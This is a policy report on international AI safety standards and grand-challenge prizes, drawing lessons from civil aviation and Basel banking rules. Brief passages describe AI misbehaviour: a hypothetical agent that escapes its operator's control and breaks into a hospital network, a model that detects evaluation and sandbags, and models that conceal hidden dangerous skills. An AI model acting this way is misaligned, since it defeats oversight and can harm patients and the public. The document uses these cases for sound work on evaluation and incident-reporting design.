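# International AI safety standards and grand challenge prizes as tools of government policy

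## How safety standards and prize competitions work as policy tools

Governments can make artificial intelligence (AI) safer by passing laws, licensing companies, funding research and setting conditions on what they buy. They can also use technical standards and prizes, which are both much older than AI. A technical standard is an agreed document on how to make, manage, measure or test something, and it becomes a common standard when several governments accept it. An inducement prize is money promised in advance to whoever reaches a stated goal. A grand challenge is a public contest to solve one hard, well-defined problem, usually with an inducement prize.

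Governments have used both tools outside AI. International flights follow safety rules that nearly every country shares, and large banks hold capital under rules that regulators negotiated in Basel. The United States chose today's main encryption standard through an open contest, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used prizes to attract engineers to work on driverless cars.

The policy debate about AI safety centres on frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. A few companies build these models and sell access worldwide, while each government writes its own rules. Common standards could bring those rules closer together. Prizes could help develop reliable tests and safeguards, which nobody yet knows how to create for many of the dangers.

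### What a standard contains

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a global business federation, defines standards in *AI governance and standards* (2025) as documents specifying "requirements, guidelines, or characteristics of a product, service, process, or system". Companies, researchers and officials write them in committees at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The committees work towards consensus, which takes time. Even the ICC, which wants governments to rely more on standards, concedes that standard-setting is often slow compared with the pace of AI development.

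A management-process standard describes how an organisation should run itself. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023. A company that adopts it must show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, keep good records about its data, and communicate clearly with partners and customers. Independent auditors can check all of this, but they are checking the company's procedures, and a well-run company can still release a dangerous model.

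A performance threshold sets a required result and leaves the method open. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close to setting one. Its glossary describes an outside attacker equivalent to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. A rule that a company's security must withstand that attacker would be a performance threshold. The chapter has no shared figure for dangerous capabilities. Each company defines its own "systemic risk tiers" and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier, so two companies could respond differently to the same test result.

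A test-method standard sets out how to measure something, so that two laboratories testing the same object get the same answer. In AI, the test is called an evaluation, a structured check of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Under the same EU chapter, a rigorous evaluation needs three properties. Internal validity means the result is accurate in the test setting, which requires large enough samples, repeated runs and test questions that were not in the training data. External validity means the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other researchers can get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions.

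Those are criteria for a good test, but a full test method would also specify the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring. A threshold such as "no more than 5% success" means little until people agree on these details.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Companies do not have to follow a standard just because a committee has published it. A government can change that most directly by citing the standard in law. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal.

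American states have taken a looser approach. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", which it defines as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, its approach to incorporating national and international standards. It does not have to adopt any of these standards, but if it breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A standard therefore becomes enforceable against a company that commits to it in its framework. The weakness of this approach is that a company can reduce its exposure to penalties by committing to less.

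New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in the State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same mechanism, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

A government can promote a standard without passing a new law by making it a condition of its contracts. Any supplier that wants the business will meet it. The ICC urges governments to do this instead of writing their own specifications, which suits its members because they would rather meet one set of requirements than many. Companies with no interest in government contracts, however, can ignore the condition.

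Licence conditions are the strictest way to enforce a standard, because a company that fails to meet the standard cannot operate. New York's law includes a requirement that resembles a licence. From January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew at least every two years. The statement must give the company's identity, addresses, owners and contact people. The law does not make this filing conditional on meeting a safety standard, though a legislature could add that condition later.

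International trade law also puts some pressure on governments to use international standards. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade aims to stop governments from using product rules as disguised protectionism. A government that writes a technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting human health or safety. A regulation that follows an international standard for such an aim is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. The WTO's own summary, *Technical barriers to trade*, describes the duty to use international standards as strong encouragement, although the treaty uses the mandatory word "shall".

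It is unclear how far this agreement covers AI. The trade rules annexed to the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* apply it to "all products, including industrial and agricultural products", and treat government purchasing specifications separately. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, which predates the AI Act, points out that many AI standards will concern services, which the agreement does not cover. A World Trade Institute working paper, *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, notes that companies embed AI in both goods and services. A surgical robot is clearly a product, but a chatbot that customers reach over the internet looks much more like a service. Most people use frontier models this way, so the agreement probably has least force where a common safety standard would matter most.

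### Degrees of alignment

Countries can align their rules without making them identical. Brookings warns against equating cooperation with complete harmonisation, since countries differ in legal tradition, economic structure and priorities. It also says that when rules diverge, companies may have to build several versions of one model, and the extra compliance work burdens small firms most.

The loosest form of alignment is a shared reporting format. Each government keeps its own reporting duties and deadlines, but companies describe incidents using the same fields so that officials can compare them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a Common Reporting Framework for AI incidents. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, the European Commission sought to align reporting with this framework for "high-risk" AI systems, the AI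 Act's category for uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The reporting duty begins in December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rule but accepts another's tests or certificates without repeating them. This works only if officials trust the foreign laboratory and believe that its test measures the same thing as theirs. Identical rules save companies the most work, but they also restrict governments the most, since none of them can then change the rule alone.

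### One incident under three sets of rules

A hypothetical case shows these differences in practice. A customer in Europe uses a frontier model to run an AI agent, which takes actions by itself. The model's developer also sells it in California and New York. The agent escapes its operator's control and breaks into a hospital's network. Equipment fails and a patient dies, though the hospital restores its systems the next day. The developer learns all of this, including its model's role, at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027.

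| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Discovery of the incident | Determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death |
| Due date in this case | Tuesday 16 March | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. | Saturday 6 March |
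| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| First report | 4 items | The same 4 items | 7 items, with 2 more to follow |

The reporting deadlines would change if the facts of the incident were slightly different. If the damage to the hospital were irreversible and the hospital counted as critical infrastructure, the EU deadline would drop to two days. If the agent were still loose and threatening lives, both states would require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

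The states ask only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Under the EU code, the developer must also report the victims, the chain of events, the evidence of the model's involvement and its own response. It must then send updates at least every four weeks and, within 60 days of resolving the incident, a final report with a root cause analysis. The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*).

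The deadlines also differ in legal force. California and New York set theirs in statute. In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires reporting "without undue delay", while the specific deadlines in days come from the voluntary code, as the law firm network act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A developer that does not follow the code may show compliance by other appropriate methods, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

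How each law or code defines an incident matters more than its reporting deadline. In a second case, outside hackers steal a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model), and nobody is hurt. Under the EU code, this is a serious cybersecurity breach, reportable within five days. In California and New York, the theft of weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, so neither state would require a report under these rules. California's statute has a second definition, in its chapter on whistleblowers, that also covers thefts that cause property damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), a study that draws on nine safety-critical industries, leaves out security incidents in which outsiders compromise a model.

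A shared format would let the developer fill in one form for all three authorities. Under mutual recognition, the other two authorities would accept the New York report, which is due first. Both states currently let their agencies accept an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of their own, but not one from another state or the EU, so the developer must send the same four items twice.

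An identical rule would save only a little paperwork. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU chapter assumed that the chapter would bind only about 5 to 15 companies, and the American forms are short. The larger benefit would be better information for officials. All three authorities would learn of the stolen weights at the same time. California and New York will each publish yearly anonymised summaries of incidents. With a shared definition, officials could add those figures to European ones, which they couldn't usefully do today because the totals would count different things.

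Someone would still have to pick the deadline. A 15-day deadline everywhere would delay New York's warnings by up to twelve days, while a 72-hour deadline everywhere would make first reports less detailed. New York kept its 72-hour deadline in an earlier round of such bargaining. But it adopted California's revenue threshold and cut its maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, sees the result as one more unique state standard, at odds with the Trump administration's wish for a single federal law.

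### Paying for results

All these rules depend on companies knowing how to detect and prevent the harms in question. Where they don't, a government can pay for research. With push funding, such as a grant, the funder pays in advance and bears the loss if the work fails. With pull funding, such as a prize, the funder pays only for results, so the researchers bear the loss.

This shifts the decision from the funder to the teams. A team that cares only about the money, and can afford to lose, should enter when

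chance of winning × purse > cost of entering.

A team with a 5% chance of winning a $10 million prize has expected winnings of $500,000. It would enter if the work cost $400,000, for an expected gain of $100,000, but not if the work cost $600,000.

Real teams are often more cautious than this. The team that spends $400,000 to enter has a 95% chance of losing all of it, and many good researchers could not raise the money. For this reason, Delaney suggests combining push and pull funding in *AI safety prizes*. In the example, a $200,000 grant would reduce the second team's own cost to $400,000, so it would enter.

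Delaney argues that a funder with high investment returns gains by paying a prize later instead of a grant now, perhaps by a factor of more than two. A reader rightly replies in a comment under the essay that if the researchers could earn the same returns, a delayed prize is worth correspondingly less to them. A distant prize therefore has to be larger to attract the same entrants.

Advocates of prizes point out that entrants may together spend more than the purse. When only one team can win, this happens only if some teams overestimate their odds or want something besides the cash. Otherwise, each team spends less than the purse multiplied by its chance of winning, and because those chances add up to at most 100%, joint spending stays below the purse. For example, if twenty teams each have a 5% chance of winning a $10 million prize and spend $400,000 each, they spend $8 million in total.

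Teams' combined spending can exceed the purse when winning brings more than cash. Delaney notes that a prestigious prize can draw far more effort than the money would justify. Suppose winning a $10 million prize also brings $10 million worth of reputation and later contracts. A 5% chance of winning is then worth $1 million, so twenty teams might each spend $900,000, for a total of $18 million. Overconfidence can also push spending above the purse. If fifty equally good teams each believe they have a 5% chance at the $10 million, when the true figure is 2%, and each spends $400,000, the total is $20 million.

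Some of that money is wasted because rival teams keep their early results secret, so several of them pay to solve the same intermediate problem. Smaller prizes for partial results can reduce this waste if winners are required to publish.

Prizes work best when the funder has a clear goal, the winner is hard to predict, and solutions are easy to check. The goal needs to be clear because entrants will aim at whatever the rules reward. A prize for the model that gives the fewest harmful answers, with no other condition, would go to a model that refuses every question. If the funder already knows which team is best, it can simply give that team a grant. Mathematics is well suited to prizes because verifying a proof is usually far easier than finding one. In policy research, judging whether a proposal is good can be harder than thinking of it. A panel of experts can judge entries when the goal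 is unclear or solutions are hard to check, but this takes up the experts' time, and entrants learn to write what the panel likes.

### Where the two tools meet

Safety standards for frontier models need test methods that researchers have not yet developed. A recital in the EU's Safety and Security Chapter describes finding the most effective safety methods as "an evolving challenge". For example, the chapter's definition of deception includes a model detecting that it is under evaluation and deliberately underperforming. A test that such a model can fool is useless as the basis of a standard, and a committee cannot specify a better one until somebody has invented it and tried it out.

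A contest could both encourage new testing methods and help a standards committee choose between them. The organiser might train a set of models, hide a dangerous skill in some of them, and invite teams to submit methods for finding it. The score would be the number of hidden skills found, minus a penalty for false alarms. The organiser could check entries easily because it knows which models have the skill, and the committee could compare the methods directly because they all run on the same models under the same conditions. However, a method that finds planted skills may still miss those that a model picks up in ordinary training and conceals by itself, so the contest can't settle whether its results would hold elsewhere.

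## Common safety rules in civil aviation

Civil aviation is the usual example of common safety standards that work. An Indonesian airline can fly an American-made airliner across several countries without any of them re-examining the plane's design first. The Chicago Convention, a treaty that about fifty countries signed in December 1944, is the basis for this. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a United Nations agency with 193 member states.

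### The treaty and its annexes

The United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948) begins by recognizing each state's sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. A foreign airline needs the state's permission to run scheduled flights there. Governments could therefore accept common rules without losing the power to turn an aircraft away.

Most of the technical detail is in annexes, which ICAO can amend without a new treaty. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices across 19 annexes and six sets of procedures. States must either follow a standard or declare that they do not, but recommended practices are only advice.

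ICAO's 36-member Council adopts an amendment by a two-thirds vote. Under Article 90, the amendment then takes effect unless a majority of all ICAO members object, so a government that does nothing in effect agrees. Members have never blocked an amendment this way, according to the explainer *ICAO Amendment Process*.

Under Article 38, a state that cannot follow a standard, or wants a different rule, must notify ICAO, and the Council tells every other state. The state does not need anyone's approval. Even with this freedom, Panama signed on the understanding that the annexes were recommendations only.

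However, opting out of a standard can restrict a state's aircraft and crews abroad. Under Article 33, states must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences, but only if the issuing state's requirements are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum. An aircraft that fell short of a standard when its state certified it must carry a list of the shortfalls, and it needs permission from each foreign state it enters.

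Article 26 and Annex 13 cover accidents. The state where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry. The state of registration may send observers and receives the findings, and under Annex 13 investigators from the country that designed the aircraft also take part. The purpose of the inquiry is to prevent future accidents. It is separate from any trial over blame, which makes it easier for pilots and engineers to speak openly.

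### From a proposal to national law

Suppose that in March 2027 a government proposes a new airworthiness standard requiring any automatic system that can push an airliner's nose down to use at least two sensors. Technical panels and ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a body of aviation experts, work on the text. ICAO estimates that this typically takes about two years, so its Council adopts the standard in March 2029. Governments can register disapproval until July, when the standard takes effect. It becomes applicable in November 2029, two years and eight months after the proposal. By then, each state should be applying it or have told ICAO how its own practice differs.

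ICAO cannot bind an aircraft manufacturer directly, so each government has to write the standard into its own regulations. A third of member states still struggle to set up procedures for doing this on time, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* for 2022 to 2024.

Article 41 gives existing designs more time by exempting any type of aircraft whose manufacturer submits a prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. In this example, a manufacturer could submit a one-sensor design until March 2032 without breaching the international standard, though a national regulator could still refuse it.

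### How ICAO checks governments

ICAO began auditing its members in 1999 and has now audited 187 of them. The auditors assess how well a government oversees its aviation industry, so a score is not a direct measure of how safe its airlines are. They work through a standard list of questions, 790 of them in the edition for 2022 to 2024, on laws, staff, licensing, inspections and other matters. The score is

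satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A state with 700 applicable questions and 483 satisfactory answers would score 69%, which was the world average in 2025, according to ICAO.

Scores varied widely around that average. At the end of 2024, states averaged 82.5% on airworthiness but only 56.1% on accident investigation. Fewer than half had an independent investigation authority, and 38% had the necessary process for investigating serious incidents that fell short of an accident. States also scored much higher on passing aviation laws (78.3%) than on fixing the safety problems they identified (57.1%). Only slightly more than 60% had an effective system for notifying ICAO of how their rules or practices differed from its standards, so its record of who follows which standard is incomplete.

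A determined government can improve its score quickly. Nigeria's rose from about 70% to 91% after a validation visit in 2026 (African Pilot, 2026). But many scores are old. ICAO completed only 20 audit activities in 2025, while seven were postponed (ICAO, *USOAP Insight*, 2026). At that pace, visiting every member once would take nearly ten years. The same newsletter lists 2,862 new findings that year and 985 closed ones.

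ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" for the most serious problems. At the end of 2024, nine remained unresolved in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe (ICAO, 2025).

### Enforcement through market access

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but governments can keep one out of their airspace. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has assessed whether foreign governments oversee their airlines to ICAO standards. If a government fails the assessment, its airlines can keep their existing US routes but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot sell seats on the foreign airlines' flights under a shared flight code. These limits applied to Mexico's airlines from May 2021 to September 2023.

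The European Union goes further and bans some airlines from its airspace. Its list of banned airlines, kept since 2006, sometimes includes every airline from a country with weak oversight. The EU added all of Indonesia's airlines in 2007 and removed the last of them in 2018.

These measures work because few international airlines want to lose access to the American or European market. A small country that banned an airline would have much less influence. Putting this kind of pressure on the United States would be harder still, since its regulator has certified many of the aircraft that other countries' airlines fly.

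### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017. Its new software, MCAS, could automatically push the nose down if it sensed that the plane was about to stall, or lose lift. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators suspected that MCAS had acted on false readings from a single faulty sensor, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. In a later review, the FAA (2021) listed reliance on one sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's ability to reset and push the nose down repeatedly as the second.

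Foreign regulators had relied heavily on the FAA's work. Eurasia Review's *EU Watchdog Wants Own Safety Tests On Grounded Boeings* explains that aviation authorities normally accepted each other's assessments without further investigation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did carry out its own initial validation of the MAX, but its director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that, under an agreement with the United States, the agency had been reducing its involvement in FAA-approved projects (Aviation Today, 2021).

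The FAA's own examination of the MAX was thin. After the second crash, it set up a review panel with experts from NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other jurisdictions, including China, Indonesia and the EU (Bellamy, 2019). The panel found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that they had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, according to Insurance Journal (2019). Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) adds that Boeing had not briefed regulators adequately. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) says the panel also found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Foreign regulators who trusted the FAA were therefore relying in part on the manufacturer's employees.

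That trust broke down within days of the second crash. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, the EU on 12 March and the FAA on 13 March. EASA then insisted on its own review before the aircraft could return to service. It sent test pilots and engineers to the certification flights, according to HeraldNet, and a team of 20 worked on the case for almost 20 months, according to Airport Technology. EASA cleared the MAX in January 2021, after the United States, Brazil and Canada had done so.

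The change continued after the MAX case. Ky said that EASA would review American designs more independently, and Air Freight News reported that this would also apply to Canadian and Brazilian aircraft. He warned that closer scrutiny would delay certification, according to Travel Weekly. AIN's *Dickson* (2021) reported that two members of the US Congress accused EASA of abandoning the established practice of relying on the FAA. Mutual recognition remains in place, but EASA now does more of its own checks on safety-critical systems.

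### The accident record

Flying has become much safer even over the past decade, with the rate of fatal accidents falling by more than a third. There was one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights worldwide in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*.

A single year's accident figures are a poor guide to aviation safety. ICAO counted four fatal accidents in 2025, down from ten in 2024, yet deaths rose from 296 to 387. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, one Air India crash caused 260 of the 2025 deaths. The airlines' association, IATA (2026), counted eight fatal accidents that year, twice ICAO's figure, apparently because the two organisations include different flights.

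It is hard to say how much of the long-term improvement is due to common rules. ICAO's audit report shows fewer fatal accidents since the audits began than there would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975–1999 had applied to later traffic. But this comparison assumes that without audits flying would have stopped getting safer in 1999, although engines, warning systems and pilot training would surely have kept improving. ICAO itself attributes the improvement partly to technology and other factors.

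According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an earlier ICAO report found that countries' audit scores correlate with their accident rates. This does not prove that common rules prevent accidents, because rich countries tend to have both better-funded regulators and newer aircraft. Common rules probably helped most by spreading safety improvements. For example, engineers invented the cockpit alarm that warns pilots of approaching terrain, and ICAO standards helped to get it into airliners worldwide. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much this spread of improvements reduced accidents.

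### How well the comparison with AI holds up

In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because their makers were held to account. He wanted the same for AI, along with common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of evaluating their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an essay on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, argues that civil aviation began with narrow, practical steps and that AI could do the same. Its proposals include a shared definition of a critical AI incident and a deadline of about 72 hours for reporting one.

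The essay's account of aviation history is doubtful. Aviation built up its technical standards gradually, but it had a broad treaty almost from the start. Governments signed a general air treaty in Paris in October 1919, when international passenger services were less than a year old. The Chicago Convention, which replaced it, has 96 articles on matters from customs to crew licences.

Aviation is a better comparison for cross-border risk. In the previous section's hospital example, an American model contributed to a death in Europe, where officials had no part in approving it. Foreign aircraft pose the same problem, and the Chicago Convention deals with it by making recognition of their airworthiness certificates depend on a minimum standard.

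Accident investigation may be the most useful part of the aviation system to copy. The EU's code of practice leaves the root cause analysis of an AI incident to the developer. An AI version of Annex 13 would put a public investigator in charge, give the developer's home government a place in the inquiry, and share the findings with other countries. Governments could agree to this before they agree on what makes a model safe. They would also have to fund the investigations, which the audit scores show many have neglected to do even in aviation.

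Withholding market access would be a less effective way to enforce safety rules in AI than it is in aviation. Frontier developers want American and European customers, much as airlines do, but an airliner has to land on a runway that a government controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run copies on their own hardware, and a ban on the developer won't remove those copies. A country might also ignore AI rules in the hope of getting ahead of its rivals, whereas it would risk losing routes if it ignored aviation rules.

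Speed is a bigger problem. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, so a standard that takes nearly three years can still be useful when it arrives. Frontier AI developers would replace their models several times in that period. An AI body would need to update its technical rules within months, or keep them so general that they mostly govern company procedures.

Aviation regulators also know far more about what goes wrong than AI regulators do. ICAO can concentrate on five types of accident because it has decades of crashes to learn from. These types, which include mid-air collisions and loss of control in flight, together accounted for more than half of fatal accidents in 2025. Many of the worst dangers of frontier AI are still predictions, and regulators have no comparable record of which safeguards prevent them.

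The 737 MAX is the aviation case that most resembles AI. The danger came from software that the manufacturer understood better than the regulator did, and the manufacturer's own employees did some of the checking. The review panel found that the FAA's certification requirements had not kept up with increasingly complex aircraft systems. A government that accepted another country's evaluation of a frontier model would face the same risk as the regulators that relied on the FAA. It would need enough experts of its own to notice what the foreign evaluation had missed.

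## Common capital rules in banking

Banking's common rules, unlike aviation's, do not rest on a treaty. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors with a secretariat in Switzerland, writes the main international standards for banks. Under the Committee's *Charter*, its decisions have no legal force. Governments adopt them anyway, including many with no seat on the Committee, according to *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*.

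The best-known standards concern capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors or lenders. When loans go bad, the owners lose their money first, so a bank with more capital can survive bigger losses. Bankers tend to want less capital because the same profit then gives shareholders a higher return. A government that raises its capital requirement alone may worry that its banks will lose business to foreign rivals, and a common minimum reduces that worry.

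### How a Basel standard becomes law

Members send senior officials with the authority to commit their institutions. These officials decide by consensus after a public consultation, which normally lasts 90 days, and seek endorsement for major decisions from the heads of the members' central banks and supervisory agencies. Each member has promised to write the standards into its own law by an agreed date and may set stricter rules, since the standards are minimums. But every standard has to go through national rule-making, which gives banks and politicians whose arguments failed in Basel another chance to press them.

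Since 2012 members have also reviewed each other's rules. Each review takes about a year, according to the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025). The country under review first assesses itself. Experts from other members then compare its regulations with the Basel text line by line and estimate how much each gap matters, using data from a sample of its banks. The country sees the draft grades and can still amend its rules until a cut-off date. A second team checks the report, and the full Committee approves it before publication.

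The reviewers assess regulations but not how well supervisors enforce them, so a country with weak supervision could still get a good grade. A bad grade leads to publicity and follow-up reviews but no fine.

### The 1988 rule

The Committee's first capital accord, from 1988, requires that

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank multiplies the value of each loan or bond by a percentage that reflects its riskiness, then adds up the results. Under the crude 1988 weights, rich countries' government bonds counted at 0%, most home loans at 50% and business loans at 100%.

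The table shows a hypothetical bank with $1 billion of assets and $55 million of capital, first under the 1988 weights and then under lower weights that the bank's own model might produce.

| | Amount | 1988 weight | Weighted amount | Model's weight | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $200m | 0% | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| Home loans | $300m | 50% | $150m | 20% | $60m |
| Business loans | $500m | 100% | $500m | 70% | $350m |
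| Total | $1,000m | | $650m | | $410m |
| Capital ratio | | | 8.5% | | 13.4% |

With the same loans and capital, the bank barely passes under the 1988 weights but looks very safe under its own. Using its own weights, it could make almost $400 million of new business loans before its ratio fell to 8%. A loss of about 4% of its assets would then wipe out its capital, compared with 5.5% at the start.

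### Banks grading their own loans

The second accord, Basel II, let large banks, with their supervisor's permission, estimate the probability that each borrower would default. Under the advanced version, they also estimated the share of the loan they would lose in a default. A formula in the accord turns these estimates into a risk weight. The weight is proportional to the share lost, so a bank that expects to lose 45% of a loan in a default needs three times as much capital for it as one that expects to lose 15%.

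The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) examines how far banks' estimates differed. The Committee gave 32 large banks the same list of borrowers, which included 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank reported only on borrowers to which it had lent, so its figures were the ones it used in practice.

The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but they disagreed about how risky each one was. For many of the government borrowers, even the middle half of the banks' estimates of loss after default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. The Committee then calculated how much a 10% capital ratio would change if each bank replaced its own risk weights with the group's median weights. The ratio would move by less than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks and by about two for the most extreme, so a reported 10% could mean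 8% at one bank and 12% at another. An earlier exercise on banks' trading portfolios had found a similar spread.

This doesn't prove banks were manipulating their models. Governments and large companies rarely default, so there is little data to estimate from, and some banks supplemented it with expert judgement. Some also gave lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region. The Committee could not determine which banks were right, because nobody knows the true risk. In a separate analysis of about 100 banks, it found that real differences in their assets could explain up to three quarters of the variation in average risk weights.

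Frontier AI developers are in a similar position when they evaluate their own models, because a low estimate of the danger can let them release a model sooner or with fewer safeguards. If developers are like banks, they may agree on which of two models is more dangerous and still disagree about whether either is safe to release, which is the judgement a safety threshold depends on. The banks' estimates were also weakest where defaults were rare, and there is no record of past cases for the worst AI dangers.

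AI has an advantage over banking here because several laboratories can run the same test on the same model as often as they like, whereas nobody can repeat a loan to see how often the borrower defaults. A government could copy the 2013 exercise by having developers and outside testers evaluate the same few models and publishing the spread of their results.

### Repairs after 2008

The 2008 financial crisis showed that banks held too little capital against large risks in mortgage-related securities and other traded assets. The Committee's response, Basel III, raised the amount and quality of capital that banks must hold. It also added a leverage ratio, which compares capital with total exposures and ignores risk weights. The invented bank's leverage ratio would be about 5.5% whichever column of the table it used.

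Basel III also requires extra capital from "global systemically important banks", whose failure would endanger the whole system. Regulators identify these banks by their size, their links to other institutions, their complexity and how hard they would be to replace, among other things. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets and a 2% surcharge must hold another $20 billion of capital.

The last part of Basel III, agreed in 2017, limits what banks can gain from their own models. Its "output floor" stops a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the 1988 weights were still standard, the floor would raise the invented bank's risk-weighted assets from $410 million to $471 million and lower its ratio from 13.4% to 11.7%. The package also includes new rules for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in the prices of assets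 that banks trade.

### Delays and departures

Most of the resistance to the final package has come from the United States. Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026) describes how American regulators proposed a version in 2023 that was stricter than the international text, then abandoned it after opposition from Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's governors. That proposal would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by 19%, and a later one would have raised them by 9%, according to Banking Dive.

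In March 2026 the regulators tried again with a much looser package. Its Basel III provisions alone would raise capital by about 1.4% on average for some banks, according to Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins*. But the package also reduces the surcharge on systemically important banks, a cut that *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (Barr, 2026) puts at $33 billion, or 3.8% of the largest banks' core capital requirements. Together with changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests, the package would lower those requirements by 4.8%. Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, was the only board member to vote against the plan. He counted more than 20 material weakenings of the Basel standard and warned of a "race to the bottom".

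Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called the deviations "modest". Bowman (2026) pointed out in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* that some differences are unavoidable because American law forbids regulators to rely on outside credit ratings when setting risk weights. She added that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part.

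Her best evidence is that the plan abolishes banks' internal models for credit risk, which makes it stricter than Basel on the problem that the 2013 study found. Barr's best evidence is in market risk, where the plan keeps internal models but drops the output floor. The plan also caps a bank's market risk requirement at the standard figure, so the bank's own model could only lower it.

In May 2026 the US Basel III proposal still had no compliance deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*).

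The EU has applied the Basel III rules, except those on market risk, since January 2025. It postponed the market-risk rules twice, to January 2027, because other jurisdictions were not making progress, according to the Council of the EU. It could not postpone them again, so the European Commission adopted a multiplier in June 2026 to offset the extra capital they would require. The relief would last three years, according to MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council can block the multiplier and were still scrutinising it in August, according to the European Banking Authority (EBA, 2026).

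Britain also waited, because it did not know when the Americans would act, according to ORX's *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*. HM Treasury says Britain's final rules take effect in January 2027, except those on internal models for market risk, which follow a year later. One large member's hesitation delayed or weakened the rules in two of the world's main financial centres, but Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, South Africa and Switzerland have already implemented the package.

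### A proposal to copy the surcharge tier

In July 2026 the ICT4Peace Foundation, a Geneva organisation that works on technology and peace, proposed using the rules for systemically important banks as a model for AI. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) argues that governments should agree on binding rules only for the most dangerous systems and leave most other matters to each country.

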